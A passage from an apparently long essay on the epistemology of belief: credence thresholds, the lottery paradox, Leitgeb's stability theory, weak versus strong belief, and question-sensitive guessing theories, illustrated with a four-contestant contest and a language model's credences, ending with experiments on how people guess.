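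Stakes alone won't solve the lottery paradox, because someone can think about a lottery when little depends on it. A defender of moving thresholds could say that thinking about all 100 tickets raises the threshold above 0.99, so the person doesn't believe that any particular ticket will lose. They might still believe, with a lower credence, that their son is at school. The more tickets a lottery has, the higher the threshold must be (above 0.999999 for a million tickets), so no fixed threshold below 1 can deal with every lottery.

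The main drawback of these views is that people can lose a belief without learning anything relevant to it. On these views, someone who has believed for years that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415 stops believing it when a stranger proposes a large enough bet. Weatherson accepts this kind of consequence.

### Beliefs that survive new information

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposes a different theory, the *stability theory of belief*. On this theory, a believed proposition must have a credence above the threshold, and its credence must stay above it if the believer learns anything they don't already disbelieve. To calculate the new credence, we *condition* on what the believer learns, which means we discard the outcomes it rules out and scale up the probabilities of the others in proportion until they add up to 1.

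With a threshold of one half, the proposition "A, B or C will win", which has a credence of 0.9 in the contest, is stable. Of all the evidence consistent with the proposition, learning that the winner is either C or D would lower its credence the most. The credences of 0.2 in C and 0.1 in D would then scale up to 2/3 and 1/3, so the credence in "A, B or C will win" would fall from 0.9 to about 0.67, which is still above one half.

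"A or B will win" starts with a credence of 0.7. The news that would lower its credence most is that A won't win. That leaves B with 0.3 against 0.3 for C and D together, so the credence in "A or B will win" falls to exactly one half. It narrowly fails, because its credence had to stay above one half. "A will win" fails from the start, because its credence is only 0.4.

A quicker test gives the same results. At a threshold of one half, a set of outcomes is stable if its least likely member is more likely than everything outside the set put together. "A, B or C" passes because 0.2 is more than 0.1, but "A or B" fails because both figures are 0.3. At a higher threshold *r*, the least likely member must be more than *r*/(1 − *r*) times as likely as everything outside. At 0.75 it must be more than three times as likely, and C is only twice as likely as D, so the only stable proposition left is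 that one of the four will win.

On Leitgeb's theory, only the believer's strongest belief has to pass this test. Their other beliefs are all the propositions that follow from it, so closure can't fail. If the model believes the strongest stable proposition at a threshold of one half, it believes that D will not win and has no opinion about which of the others will. It doesn't believe that A will not win, even though its credence in that is 0.6. Flaminio and colleagues point out that, on this theory, a credence above the threshold is necessary for belief but not sufficient.

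The theory also avoids the lottery paradox. Any set that leaves out even one of the 100 tickets fails the test, because the tickets in the set are no more likely to win than those outside it. The person therefore believes only that some ticket will win.

This result depends on treating each ticket as a separate possibility. A ticket holder could consider just two possibilities, that their own ticket wins (0.01) and that it loses (0.99). The second is then stable, and they believe that their ticket will lose.

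People normally ignore some distinctions when listing possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the example of Sophia, who wants to know who will be the next mayor of Vienna but doesn't care whether the mayor will be left-handed. On the stability theory, however, adding an irrelevant distinction can remove a belief. Suppose the model in the contest example distinguishes between C winning narrowly and C winning easily, and gives each a credence of 0.1. The least likely possibility in "A, B or C" is now exactly as likely as D, so the proposition is no longer stable. The model stops believing that D will lose, although its credence in a win for D hasn't changed.

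A small change in the numbers can matter just as much. If one percentage point moves from C to B, the comparison for "A or B" becomes 0.31 against 0.29. That makes "A or B" stable, so the model now believes that both C and D will lose. Two runs of a language model can easily produce percentages that differ by more than one point.

### When a plain threshold is enough

Threshold beliefs sometimes satisfy closure, and Flaminio and colleagues work out when. They consider a finite list of outcomes, each with some chance of happening. They say that the probabilities have a *step* if some outcome is more likely than all the less likely outcomes put together. There must be at least one less likely outcome, so there is no step when all the outcomes are equally likely.

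They prove that some threshold between one half and 1 produces beliefs that satisfy closure and include more than logical truths if and only if there is a step. The contest has one step, at C, because C's 0.2 is more than D's 0.1. B's 0.3 only equals the total for C and D, and A's 0.4 is less than the total for the other three. Because of the step at C, any threshold above 0.8 and no higher than 0.9 will work. At 0.85, for instance, the model believes that D will lose but no longer believes that C will lose, so the conflict that arose at 0.75 disappears.

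The step test is the same comparison as Leitgeb's test with a threshold of one half, and picks out the same belief here. If we also apply Leitgeb's test at 0.85, it is harder to pass, because C must then be more than five times as likely as D.

Closure also requires a higher threshold when more possibilities remain open. If the strongest belief leaves *n* outcomes open, each must be more likely than all the outcomes it rules out combined. The ruled-out outcomes must therefore have a total probability below 1/(*n* + 1), and the belief itself a probability above *n*/(*n* + 1). For example, a belief that leaves three contestants in the running needs a probability above 0.75, and one that leaves 99 possibilities open needs a probability above 0.99.

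Some probability distributions have more than one step. In an example from Flaminio and colleagues, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. If these were the chances of A, B, C and D winning, a threshold of 0.6 would give the belief that A will win, while a threshold of 0.9 would give only the belief that A or B will win. Both sets of beliefs satisfy closure, so closure doesn't determine which threshold to use.

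Flaminio and colleagues also describe a way to change beliefs as little as possible. When someone accepts a proposition that was below the threshold, its probability rises only to the threshold, and the outcomes within it keep their relative probabilities. Sometimes this restores closure, as it does in the original contest with a threshold of 0.75. Accepting "A or B" would raise its probability from 0.7 to 0.75, and the chances of A, B, C and D would become roughly 43%, 32%, 17% and 8%. The model would then believe that C will lose, that D will lose and that neither will win.

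### What we need besides the probability

If the threshold moves, we need to know a person's situation as well as their credence in a proposition to tell whether they believe it. On the stability theory, we also need their credences in the other outcomes. Imagine a second contest with ten evenly matched contestants, including D. The model's credence that D will lose is 0.9, as in the four-way contest. At a threshold of one half, the model can believe that D will lose in the four-way contest but not in the ten-way one, because each of the other nine is only as likely to win as D. Researchers who asked the model only about D would get 0.9 both times and couldn't tell the two cases apart.

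Even a full set of credences might not be enough to determine belief. *Belief and Evidence* (Schultheis 2018) argues that conflicting evidence, such as two doctors' incompatible diagnoses, can take away a person's entitlement to believe something without making it less probable. The argument targets the simple threshold view, Leitgeb's theory and a theory that replaces exact credences with imprecise ones.

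A defender of the threshold view could reply that when two doctors disagree, each diagnosis usually becomes less probable. Schultheis's argument depends on cases in which the probability stays the same. If there are such cases, the normative threshold view is false, because the person's high credence is still rational but the belief isn't. They would also count against the descriptive view, because if the belief just is the credence, it is hard to see how one could be irrational while the other is rational. To work out what a person may believe, we would then need to know whether their sources of evidence agree, as well as how probable the evidence makes each proposition.

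## Whether one can believe what one thinks improbable

If belief requires a probability above a fixed threshold, and that threshold is more than one half, nobody can believe something they think is more likely to be false than true. The philosopher Richard Swinburne allowed for such beliefs in *Faith and Reason* (1981). He held that believing a proposition normally means thinking it more probable than its negation. But when people compare several alternatives, he argued, they believe one if they think it more probable than each of the others, even if it is less probable than the others combined. A Christian could therefore believe the Nicene Creed while thinking that it contains a mistake, as long as every rival creed seemed less probable. Similarly, a model that gives contestant A a 40% chance of winning, and nobody else more than 30%, could believe that A will win.

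Maitzen (1991), in *Swinburne on credal belief*, objects with an example of five incompatible propositions with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and a 0.1 chance that all five are false. On Swinburne's account, someone with these credences believes the first proposition, although they are 70% confident that they would lose a bet on it. Maitzen says this person has a hunch rather than a belief. Swinburne had earlier added the condition that a believed proposition must also be more probable than the possibility that all the alternatives are false, but the first proposition meets this condition, because 0.3 is more than 0.1.

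If Swinburne is right, a believer and an unbeliever can agree that a creed is probably false. Maitzen finds that implausible, since people who recite a creed are supposed to be professing that it is true. He compares Swinburne's believer to a scientist who adopts a working hypothesis. The scientist may think the hypothesis is probably false but still worth testing, and adopting it for that purpose isn't believing it.

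Swinburne's account also gives odd results when the alternatives have parts. In another of Maitzen's examples, a creed consists of two articles. The whole creed has a probability of 0.36, and no rival combination of articles has more than 0.34. But the second article has a probability of 0.45, while a rival article that contradicts it has 0.5. Someone who compares whole creeds would believe this one, but someone with the same credences who compares single articles would believe that its second article is false.

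Maitzen requires a probability above one half for the creed as a whole. He thinks believers can meet this standard because the articles of a real creed support one another. For example, someone who already accepted the Incarnation, the Crucifixion and the Ascension would find the Resurrection almost certain.

### The argument from ordinary speech

Maitzen's main evidence is that it sounds wrong to call an improbable hunch a belief. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, also rely on how people talk, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They reject the idea that believing something takes as much evidence as asserting it. Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, sets out the reasoning behind their view in three premises:

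1. Belief is the state that the ordinary word "believes" refers to.
2. "Thinks" and "believes" mean the same thing.
3. Thinking something requires very little evidence.

If all three are true, believing something requires very little evidence.

The first premise is mostly a decision about how to use the word "belief". Holguín supports the second with sentences that should make sense if thinking and believing are different. In one, a speaker says that their friends think they are a good person, "but my mom believes I am". The contrast is hard to understand, but it becomes clear if we replace "believes" with "is sure".

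Several kinds of evidence support the third premise. "It's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds bad, whereas "I think it's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds fine. Thinking also seems to require no more than some plainly weak states do, since it would be odd to say that Tim is of the opinion that it will rain but doesn't think it will. Hawthorne and colleagues more tentatively suggest the same about suspecting or half-expecting that it will rain.

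Another piece of evidence is *neg-raising*. Listeners usually take "I don't believe it will rain" to mean "I believe it won't rain", as though the "not" belonged in the second half of the sentence. Taken literally, the sentence only denies that the speaker believes it will rain, so someone with no opinion about the weather could truthfully say it. Nobody takes "I'm not certain it will rain" to mean "I'm certain it won't". "Want" and "advise" work like "believe", while the stronger verbs "need" and "command" work like "certain". Hawthorne and colleagues conclude that "believe" belongs with weaker verbs like "want" and "advise".

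Strength might matter because it affects how often listeners are wrong to treat "doesn't believe it will rain" as "believes it won't rain". If "believe" means "think more likely than not", they are wrong only about someone whose credence is exactly 0.5, which is rare. If belief required a credence of at least 0.95, they would be wrong about everyone whose credence in rain was between 0.05 and 0.95.

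However, neg-raising also depends on convention. "Hope" and its German equivalent, "hoffen", differ in whether they allow it, and English speakers disagree about "guess". Clarke (2022) gives these examples in *Strong Belief is Ordinary* and notes that Rothschild himself now regards neg-raising as only suggestive. Even without exceptions, neg-raising would only support the view that belief requires a credence just over one half. The evidence that people can believe things at lower credences comes from contests with more than two possible winners. Hawthorne and colleagues credit Jeremy Goodman with an example in which horses A, B and C have chances of winning of 45%, 28% and 27%. It seems fine to say "I think horse A will win", although A will probably lose.

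### The 48-ticket lottery

Holguín gives the example of a lottery with 100 tickets. One person, A, holds 48 of them, and 52 other people hold one each. If a friend asks us who we think will win, "A" is a reasonable answer, because A is 48 times as likely to win as anyone else. But our credence that A will win is only 0.48. So it seems that a person can rationally think something they consider more likely to be false than true.

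Holguín extends this to any credence above zero. If A holds 10 of 1,000 tickets and 990 other people hold one each, "A" is still a reasonable answer, with a credence of 0.01. If A holds 2 of 10,000 tickets and nobody else has more than one, the credence is 0.0002. As A's lead or chances shrink, it becomes more tempting not to name anyone, but Holguín holds that naming A never becomes irrational. He uses the term *extreme weakness* for the claim that no credence above zero is too low for someone to think a proposition rationally. People still can't rationally think whatever they like. Nobody who knew the numbers could reasonably think that a person with a single ticket would win, whereas they could think it of A, because A is ahead of the alternatives. Holguín develops this into a theory on which thinking is a kind of guessing.

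The friend's question, "Who do you think will win?", assumes that we think somebody will, so perhaps we answer "A" just to be cooperative. Holguín replies that "Who are you sure will win?" makes the same kind of assumption, yet people would answer it with "No one". People can also say "I think A will win" unprompted without seeming irrational to anyone who overhears. These are good reasons to conclude that "think" is less demanding than "sure", but they don't rule out Maitzen's view that the speaker has only a hunch, because people can volunteer hunches too.

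We could just as reasonably tell the friend "I don't know" or "There isn't anyone I think will win". Holguín denies that evidence always permits only one attitude. If it did, at least one of these answers would be a mistake, and "A" might seem more likely to be the mistaken one. Even if A held 99 of the 100 tickets, it would be acceptable to have no view about who will win. But nobody would infer that people who say "I think A will win" in that case don't really think so.

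This freedom to answer or decline limits what we can learn from credences. Suppose two people both give four horses chances of 35%, 30%, 20% and 15% of winning, but one thinks the favourite will win and the other has no view. They would accept the same bets, and neither would assert that the favourite will win or rely on it when planning. Holguín concludes that neither their credences nor their wider behaviour determines what they think. He says the difference comes from an often unconscious choice, like calling heads or tails before a coin lands.

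If this is also what belief is, beliefs can't play many of the roles that philosophers have given them. When Renzo chose a train, for instance, he took the fares for granted, which he couldn't have done if he were only guessing them. Holguín accepts this consequence. Someone who knows that a horse has only a 10% chance of winning may rationally think it will win, but can't rationally assert that it will, plan around its winning or bet on it at even money.

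### Hedges

When people say "I think A will win", they may not be reporting a belief. Nagel cites a study of spoken English in which "I think" or "I believe" was the main clause in fewer than 5% of cases. Far more often, the phrase qualifies a statement about something else. If a conspiracy theorist says "I think it was Bush who planned the 9/11 attacks", we normally hear a false statement about the attacks rather than a true statement about the speaker's mind.

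Holguín replies that "I think" can make a statement more tentative, and that the best explanation is that thinking something requires little evidence. Clarke has a different explanation, which works even if belief is strong. An assertion normally conveys that the speaker believes it, so adding "I believe" is unnecessary. Listeners look for a reason for the extra words and may conclude that the speaker is offering a personal view that others might not share.

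Clarke adds that a remark can be acceptable because of what it suggests, even if it is literally false. When Abraham Lincoln asked the congressman Thaddeus Stevens whether Simon Cameron would steal, Stevens is supposed to have replied that Cameron "would not steal a red-hot stove". Stevens meant that Cameron would steal anything else, and the reply would have conveyed this just as well if it were false and Cameron would have stolen the stove too. Similarly, "I believe it will rain" might be a good way to say that rain is likely, even if the speaker doesn't believe it will rain.

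Reports of other people's beliefs are harder to explain away as hedges, though Nagel points out that they can be used to hedge too. Someone asked "Who was Louise with last night?" might answer "Henry thinks that she was with Bill", mainly to give a tentative answer about Louise. But the speaker is still saying something about Henry's mind, so if "Henry thinks A will win" sounds true when Henry's credence is 0.48, hedging alone doesn't explain why.

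### Whether "thinks" and "believes" are alike

Nagel accepts that "think" and "believe" are largely interchangeable when a proposition follows them, but she objects that we can't learn what belief is just from how people use either word. Williamson accepts that "believe" sometimes expresses a weak commitment, but holds that it often expresses the strong state of relying on a proposition as a premise. He points to philosophers' long debate about whether knowledge requires belief. Hundreds of native English speakers took part, and the published objections were that belief was too strong a requirement, never that it was too weak. If believing something only meant thinking it likely, it would be strange that none of them noticed.

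Defenders of weak belief can answer that context often makes a weak word convey something stronger. For example, "I've had breakfast" usually conveys that the speaker has had it today, although that isn't part of the sentence's literal meaning. This would explain why philosophers associate "believe" with strong conviction, but not why so many missed the weaker meaning when looking for counterexamples.

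In Clarke's example, a detective looking for a missing person says "I think he's dead, but I won't believe it until I see the body." This sounds natural, so "think" and "believe" may not always be interchangeable. Clarke's main argument doesn't depend on this, however, because even if both words always refer to a weak state, English may have other ways to attribute a strong one.

Clarke found them by comparing English translations of a verse in St Paul's letter to the Romans, using them as a kind of thesaurus, and then looking for modern, mostly secular uses of the expressions. He settled on four: "has concluded", "is satisfied", "holds" and "maintains". None of them allows neg-raising. For example, "Tim hasn't concluded that it's legal to turn right here" doesn't suggest that Tim has concluded it's illegal. It also makes sense to say that Tim thinks or suspects that the turn is legal but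 isn't satisfied that it is. So these expressions seem to require more than thinking something likely. They don't require certainty either, because "Tim has concluded that he can turn right here, but he isn't certain" sounds fine.

One could object that "maintains" describes what people say, and that "has concluded" describes a belief together with how someone reached it, so the belief itself might still be weak. Clarke replies that a strong notion of belief could combine weak belief with a decisive weighing of the evidence and still be an everyday notion of a state that entitles people to make assertions. That gives defenders of weak belief much of what they want, since "believe" could still name the weak part, but it leaves them without grounds for saying that philosophers invented strong belief.

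### Loose speech about strong belief

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that even to think something is to have a credence of 1 in it, but that we often speak loosely about who does. People say "It's three o'clock" at two minutes to three because that is near enough for most purposes. In the same way, we can say that someone thinks it will rain if their credence is near enough to 1.

Holguín argues that what counts as "near enough" would have to differ from one proposition to another. In the 48-ticket lottery, a credence of 0.48 that A will win would have to be near enough to 1, while a credence of 0.52 that A will lose could not be. Otherwise we could say that the same person thinks both that A will win and that A won't.

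Different standards for different propositions solve only part of the problem. Suppose one bettor learns that horses A, B and C have chances of winning of 40%, 35% and 25%, and another learns that their chances are 45%, 50% and 5%. The first can rationally think that A will win. The second gives A a better chance but can't rationally think that it will win, because B is the favourite. If 0.40 is near enough to 1, then 0.45 should be too. If Moss replied that each bettor's situation sets its own standard, the standard would depend on the other horses' chances, and those chances would be a better explanation of what the bettors think than nearness to 1 is.

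Loose speech also tends to sound wrong when the speaker mentions the exception. We can say "Everyone came to the party" if one guest stayed at home, but "Everyone came to the party, but Tom didn't" sounds contradictory in a way that "She thinks it's raining, but she isn't sure" doesn't. Moss's account is more convincing for credences just short of certainty than for the low credence someone might have that the favourite will win a crowded race.

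### Doubts about the examples

Clarke also questions whether the contests tell us much about belief in general. With horse races, elections and unsolved murders, everyone assumes the evidence is inconclusive, so people who ask for an opinion expect only a guess. It doesn't follow that people never have anything more than a guess.

Clarke is also not confident that the most likely outcome is the only reasonable guess. He describes two baseball podcasters discussing what a young player will do in his first major-league plate appearance. One only gives a percentage for each outcome. The other seems to accept the same percentages but guesses that the player will walk, which isn't the most likely outcome. Clarke understands why someone might think it a mistake to add any guess to the percentages, but if guessing is reasonable at all, he has trouble seeing what is wrong with guessing a walk.

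Clarke adds that bettors often back horses other than the favourite. This is weaker evidence, because bookmakers pay more when an outsider wins, so betting on one can be good value even for someone who thinks the favourite will win. He trusts his own intuitions about these cases no more than Holguín's, and would like researchers to test how ordinary people judge guesses.

Existing experiments address a different question. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo ran three studies, with 1,843 participants in total, on whether ordinary people have more than one notion of belief. They found that people distinguish beliefs that mainly serve to track the truth from beliefs that mainly serve other purposes, such as signalling group membership. Clarke also cites Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen, who used experiments and a large collection of texts to argue that "think" and "believe" differ in meaning.

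This research is a problem for the first two premises of the argument for weak belief, because it suggests that "believes" may not refer to a single everyday state and may not always mean the same as "thinks". It doesn't show whether people can believe what they think improbable, because the distinction that Vesga and her colleagues studied concerns what a belief is for, and someone could hold either kind with great confidence. The lottery surveys that Nagel discusses don't help either, because they concern a ticket that will almost certainly lose. A better test would be to describe the 48-ticket lottery to participants and ask them whether someone who picks A believes that A will win or is only guessing.

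### How much of the dispute is about words

So far, Maitzen and Holguín disagree only over what to call a belief, since they could agree on everything that someone who picks A would say and do. This person says "I think A will win", refuses an even-money bet on A and wouldn't be surprised if A lost. Maitzen would call their state a hunch, while Holguín would call it a belief if thinking is believing, which he finds likely but doesn't insist on.

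Some defenders of strong belief say they aren't trying to describe what "belief" ordinarily means. Daniel Greco, who thinks belief requires a credence of 1, says this claim is worth taking seriously only if "belief" has a more technical meaning. Holguín suggests that such philosophers may have been studying what it is to be sure of something, and that they could also call their subject *acceptance*, meaning a readiness to do such things as rely on a proposition and assert it. (This is more demanding than acceptance in Lennertz's sense, which includes working assumptions that people think are false.) Clarke allows many everyday notions of belief, as long as a strong one is among them.

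Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used "believe" in the same way. One is whether picking a favourite adds anything to a person's credences. Holguín says it adds a choice, but a sceptic could reply that if two people have the same credences and would make the same bets and plans, they differ only in how they answer a question. Another is whether people also have a stronger state that lets them take things for granted, as Ross and Schroeder argue, or whether high credences are enough for that.

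The distinction between weak and strong belief also matters for the bookmaker's model, which told a customer that A would win when its credence was 0.4. With that credence, the model could have weakly believed that A would win, or it could have had no view. If Hawthorne and colleagues are right, even a model with the weak belief would have had far too little evidence to assert that A would win, and the customer had reason to assume that it had more. The model would not have misled the customer by saying "I think A will win, but there's a good chance that A won't."

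## How the question asked can select the belief

If it is reasonable to think that the favourite will win, then what it is reasonable to think depends on which alternatives are being compared. Suppose A is the most likely winner in a field of four but is still more likely to lose than to win. Then the most likely answer to "Who will win?" is "A", but the most likely answer to "Will A win?" is "no". Several philosophers conclude that a belief is always an answer to some question, so changing the question can change the belief even if every credence stays the same.

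### Best guesses

Like many linguists, Holguín treats a question as a list of answers, exactly one of which is true. In the contest, "Who will win?" has four answers, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for A, B, C and D. "Will A win?" has two answers, yes at 40% and no at 60%. What someone thinks depends on the *question under discussion*, which is the question they are addressing, even if no one has asked it aloud.

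Holguín starts with the rule that people may think whatever follows from their most probable answer to the question under discussion, together with anything they are sure of. When the question is "Who will win?", the model's most probable answer is A, so it may think that A will win and therefore that B will lose. When the question is "Will A win?", its most probable answer is no, so it may think that A won't win. The rule therefore allows both of the model's replies, "A" and "No", without any change in its credences.

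The list of answers has to cover every possibility. Otherwise, people could justify almost any opinion by comparing it with something absurd. For example, if the only choices were "D will win" and "2 + 2 = 5", the best guess would be "D will win".

The simple rule is slightly too permissive. Suppose someone says, "There's nobody in particular I think will win, but I think it'll be A or C." This sounds like wishful thinking, since B has a better chance than C. But "A or C" follows from "A", so the rule permits it. Holguín therefore adds that the strongest answer a person accepts can't leave out any possibility at least as probable as one it includes. In the contest, only four answers meet this condition: "A", "A or B", "A, B or C", and "one of the four". Someone can still rationally think that A or C will win, but only if this is because they think A will.

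### Why a threshold can't do the same job

If a model has credence 0.4 that A will win and 0.6 that A won't, a fixed threshold low enough to let it believe that A will win would also make it believe that A won't. Kevin Dorst has proposed letting the threshold vary with both the context and the proposition. He requires the thresholds for a proposition and its negation to add up to at least 1, so that nobody can rationally believe both. With a threshold of 0.35 for "A will win" and 0.65 for "A won't win", the model would believe only that A will win.

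This still can't account for the two bettors from the previous section. No threshold for "A will win" fits both, because the bettor who should think A will win gives A a 40% chance, while the one who shouldn't gives A 45%. The second shouldn't think so because they give B an even better chance. Holguín compares this to Jeff Bezos, who can get richer and still drop from the richest person in the world to the second richest if Elon Musk's fortune grows faster.

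Holguín calls the relationship between credence and rational thinking *non-monotonic*, which means that a higher credence in a claim doesn't always make it more rational to think the claim is true. If a person starts with the first bettor's credences and then gets evidence that moves them to the second bettor's, their credence that A will win rises, but they should stop thinking that A will win.

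### James Bond and closure

In another of Holguín's examples, James Bond has a 40% chance of being in London and a 20% chance of being in each of Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. If someone asked us which city he is in, we could reasonably say we think he is in London. If they asked which country, we would more naturally pick Germany, which has a 60% chance, than the United Kingdom, which has 40%.

This looks like a failure of closure. We think Bond is in London, and we are certain that London is in the United Kingdom, but we don't seem to think he is in the United Kingdom. In the lottery and preface paradoxes, closure fails because small risks add up. Here, the inference adds no risk, because "Bond is in London" and "Bond is in the United Kingdom" both have a probability of 40%.

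Holguín answers that closure holds as long as the question stays the same. If we are asking which city Bond is in, we may think that he is in London and therefore in the United Kingdom. If we are asking which country he is in, we may think that he is in Germany, and then we may not think he is in London. Holguín treats the lottery paradox the same way. If the question is whether ticket 7 will win, we may think it won't. If the question is which of the 100 tickets will win, no ticket is the favourite, so we may not think of any particular ticket that it will lose. We never hold all the conflicting beliefs as answers to a single question.

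A more detailed question can also change which answer is best. Suppose we ask who will win the contest and, if A wins, whether the win will be narrow or easy. If A has a 20% chance of each kind of win, the most probable answer is now B, at 30%.

If beliefs depend on questions in this way, it is surprising that people rarely notice. Nobody would say, "I think Bond is in London rather than Berlin, but I also think he's in Germany rather than the United Kingdom." Someone who answered "London" to one question and "Germany" to the next would seem to think that London is in Germany. Holguín replies that people also miss shifts in the meaning of other words, such as "can". "Ann can speak Finnish, but she can only speak English" sounds contradictory, even though she can speak Finnish in one sense (she could learn it) and can't in another. He adds that every theory has to explain why "London" and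 "Germany" each sound fine on their own.

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, suggest that questions are "sticky". If someone has just said where they think a student will go to law school, that question can still be under discussion when we ask, "So do you think he'll go there?", and "Yes" is then a natural reply. On this suggestion, someone who answers "A" to "Who will win?" might well go on to answer "Yes" to "Will A win?", whereas someone asked only the second question would say "No".

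### What a guess is worth

Holguín's condition leaves four acceptable answers to "Who will win?", and he thinks people simply choose among them. Dorst and Mandelkern try to explain the choice by arguing that a guesser wants both to be right and to narrow down the possibilities, and that these aims conflict. The answer "One of the four" is certain to be true but rules nothing out, while "A" rules out the other three candidates but is probably false.

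They give a false guess a value of 0. The value of a true guess depends on the share of the possible answers that it rules out, and on a number *J*, which is at least 1 and measures how much the guesser values being informative:

value if true = *J*^(share of answers ruled out).

A true guess that rules out nothing is therefore worth 1, whatever *J* is. As a true guess rules out more and more of a long list, its value approaches *J*. To get the expected value of a guess, we multiply its value if true by its probability:

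expected value = probability × *J*^(share of answers ruled out).

In the contest, "A" rules out three of the four answers, so its expected value is 0.4 × *J*^(3/4). "A or B" rules out two, so its expected value is 0.7 × *J*^(1/2). The table gives the results for three values of *J*.

| Guess | Probability | Share ruled out | Value if *J* = 2 | Value if *J* = 5 | Value if *J* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
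| A | 0.4 | 3/4 | 0.67 | 1.34 | **2.58** |
| A or B | 0.7 | 1/2 | 0.99 | **1.57** | 2.42 |
| A, B or C | 0.9 | 1/4 | **1.07** | 1.35 | 1.68 |
| One of the four | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"A" is a better guess than "A or B" when *J*^(1/4) is more than 0.7/0.4, which means *J* is above about 9.4. By similar calculations, "A or B" is best when *J* is between about 2.7 and 9.4, and "A, B or C" is best between about 1.5 and 2.7. Below about 1.5, the best guess is that one of the four will win.

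The formula also explains why some guesses are never reasonable. "A or C" rules out as many answers as "A or B" but is less likely to be true, so it is a worse guess whatever *J* is. "B, C or D" is worse than "A, B or C" for the same reason, so "not A", which means the same as "B, C or D", would be an odd reply to "Who will win?". But when the question is "Will A win?", "yes" and "no" each rule out one of two answers, so "no" is the better guess because it is more probable. "A will win and it's cold in London" is never the best guess about who will win, because "A will win" is more probable and rules out just as many contestants.

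Dorst and Mandelkern point out that other formulas would produce most of these patterns, as long as true guesses are always better than false ones and their value depends only on how many answers they rule out. So the exact figure of 9.4 has no special significance.

They regard *J* as part of a person's state of mind, as an attitude to risk might be, and think it can change from one question to the next. They don't think it responds to practical stakes. If someone threatens to punch us unless we guess the exact number of jelly beans in a jar, we will name a number, but the threat doesn't change what we think. A listener may be able to tell roughly how high *J* is from phrases like "definitely" and "I'd guess".

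They also suggest that people tend to choose a *J* that makes one guess stand out. In the contest, "A or B" can be about 17% better than its nearest rival with the right *J*, while "A" can be 33% better than its nearest rival. If two contestants had equal chances, a guess that included only one of them could never beat the same guess with the other in its place. This would explain why people seem reluctant to separate possibilities that are about equally likely.

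Dorst and Mandelkern accept Holguín's idea that people believe whatever follows from their best guess, but their formula doesn't depend on it. They say it should be uncontroversial that people can *guess* something improbable, but acknowledge that it is controversial whether people can *believe* it. Maitzen, for instance, could accept the whole theory as an account of hunches.

Dorst and Mandelkern go further than Hawthorne and colleagues on assertion. They propose that the basic rule of conversation is to say one's best guess. People often answer "What's going to happen in the primary?" with something like "It'll be Biden or Bernie", although they are plainly not certain. By that rule, if a customer asked the bookmaker's model who would win, it could have had good enough reason to say A. Dorst and Mandelkern allow that some statements may be assertions in a stricter sense, which requires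 certainty, and a customer about to bet on the answer presumably wants one of those.

### A threshold for beating rivals

Jovićević (2025), in *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief*, brings back a threshold but uses it to compare an answer with its rivals. To be believed, an answer must be more than *t* times as probable as every equally specific rival, where *t* is at least 1 and higher for more cautious people. If several answers pass, the person believes the most specific one.

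"A" is 4/3 times as probable as its closest rival, "B", so the model believes that A will win if *t* is below about 1.33. If *t* is higher, we consider answers that name two contestants. The two must be adjacent in the order of probability, so "A or B" (0.7) competes with "B or C" (0.5) and "C or D" (0.3) but not with "A or C". The model believes that A or B will win if *t* is below 1.4. If *t* is higher still, we consider answers that name three. "A, B or C" (0.9) competes only with "B, C or D" (0.6), so the model believes it if *t* is below 1.5. At 1.5 or above, the model has no view about who will win.

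Jovićević's rule differs from Dorst and Mandelkern's when two answers are equally probable. They think it is fine to guess that a fair coin will land heads. On Jovićević's rule, nobody can rationally believe this, because heads is no more probable than tails. Holguín's condition also rules out this belief, although he compares choosing what to think to calling heads or tails.

Jovićević's view faces a problem when someone tosses a different coin until it lands heads and we ask which toss that will be. The chance is 1/2 for the first toss, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. The first toss is twice as likely as the second, so we can believe it will be the first if *t* is below 2. But "one of the first ten" is exactly twice as likely as its closest rival, "one of the second to the eleventh", and the same is true for any number of tosses. So if *t* is 2 or more, we can't believe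 that heads will come up within ten tosses, although the probability is over 99.9%.

Jovićević gives two replies. The first is that saying "within the first ten" would mislead a listener by suggesting that the chances drop sharply after the tenth toss, when they halve with every toss. The second is that we can believe the coin will land heads within the first ten tosses if we are answering a different question, "Will it land heads within ten tosses?" This explains why the belief seems so reasonable, but it is still strange that someone asking which toss will land heads first can't believe something so close to certain.

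### What people guess

In *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025) experimentally test these ideas against the theory that a guess is a compressed summary of what the guesser thinks about all the possibilities. If someone says that a ball will be "red or green", a listener can infer that red and green are each more likely than the other colours, but not which of the two is more likely. On this theory, a good guess leads the listener to probabilities close to the speaker's own. If listeners assume that each outcome mentioned is twice as likely as each one left out, the best summary of the contest is "A or B", which would lead them to give A and B a 33% chance each and C and D 17% each.

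In the first study, 77 people in two groups looked at pictures of boxes containing 12 balls in four colours and rated guesses about which colour someone would draw. About half of them gave higher ratings to more probable guesses, so they rated guesses that named all four colours highest. Most of the others gave ratings that fitted the compression theory better than they fitted Dorst and Mandelkern's formula. Quillien and colleagues suspected that rating guesses was an unnatural task, so in the second study they had people make their own guesses.

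In that study, 64 participants completed the sentence "The ball drawn from the box will probably be" for each of 13 boxes by choosing one or more colours. In 98% of their guesses, whenever they included a colour, they also included every more common colour. Random guessing would have achieved this 41% of the time. Participants rarely chose all four colours unless the colours were equally common, even though choosing all four would have guaranteed a correct guess, so they weren't just trying to be right.

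The theories give different results for a box with five balls of one colour, three each of two others and one of a fourth. On Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, someone whose *J* is between about 3.6 and 6.6 should name two colours, which means choosing arbitrarily between the two tied colours. On the compression theory, naming two colours is worse than naming one or three. Most participants named one or three. Jovićević's rule never breaks the tie, but it can't produce the three-colour answer either. The most common colour is 5/3 times as likely as its closest rival, while the top three together are only 11/7 times as likely as their closest rival, so anyone cautious enough to reject the one-colour answer would also reject the three-colour answer.

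The compression theory matched the overall pattern of guesses better, with a correlation of 0.96 against 0.93 for the formula. But the formula was the best fit for 27 participants and the compression theory for only 15. Some people always named only the most common colour, which a high *J* explains easily. Naming one colour was also the least work, because each extra colour required another click.

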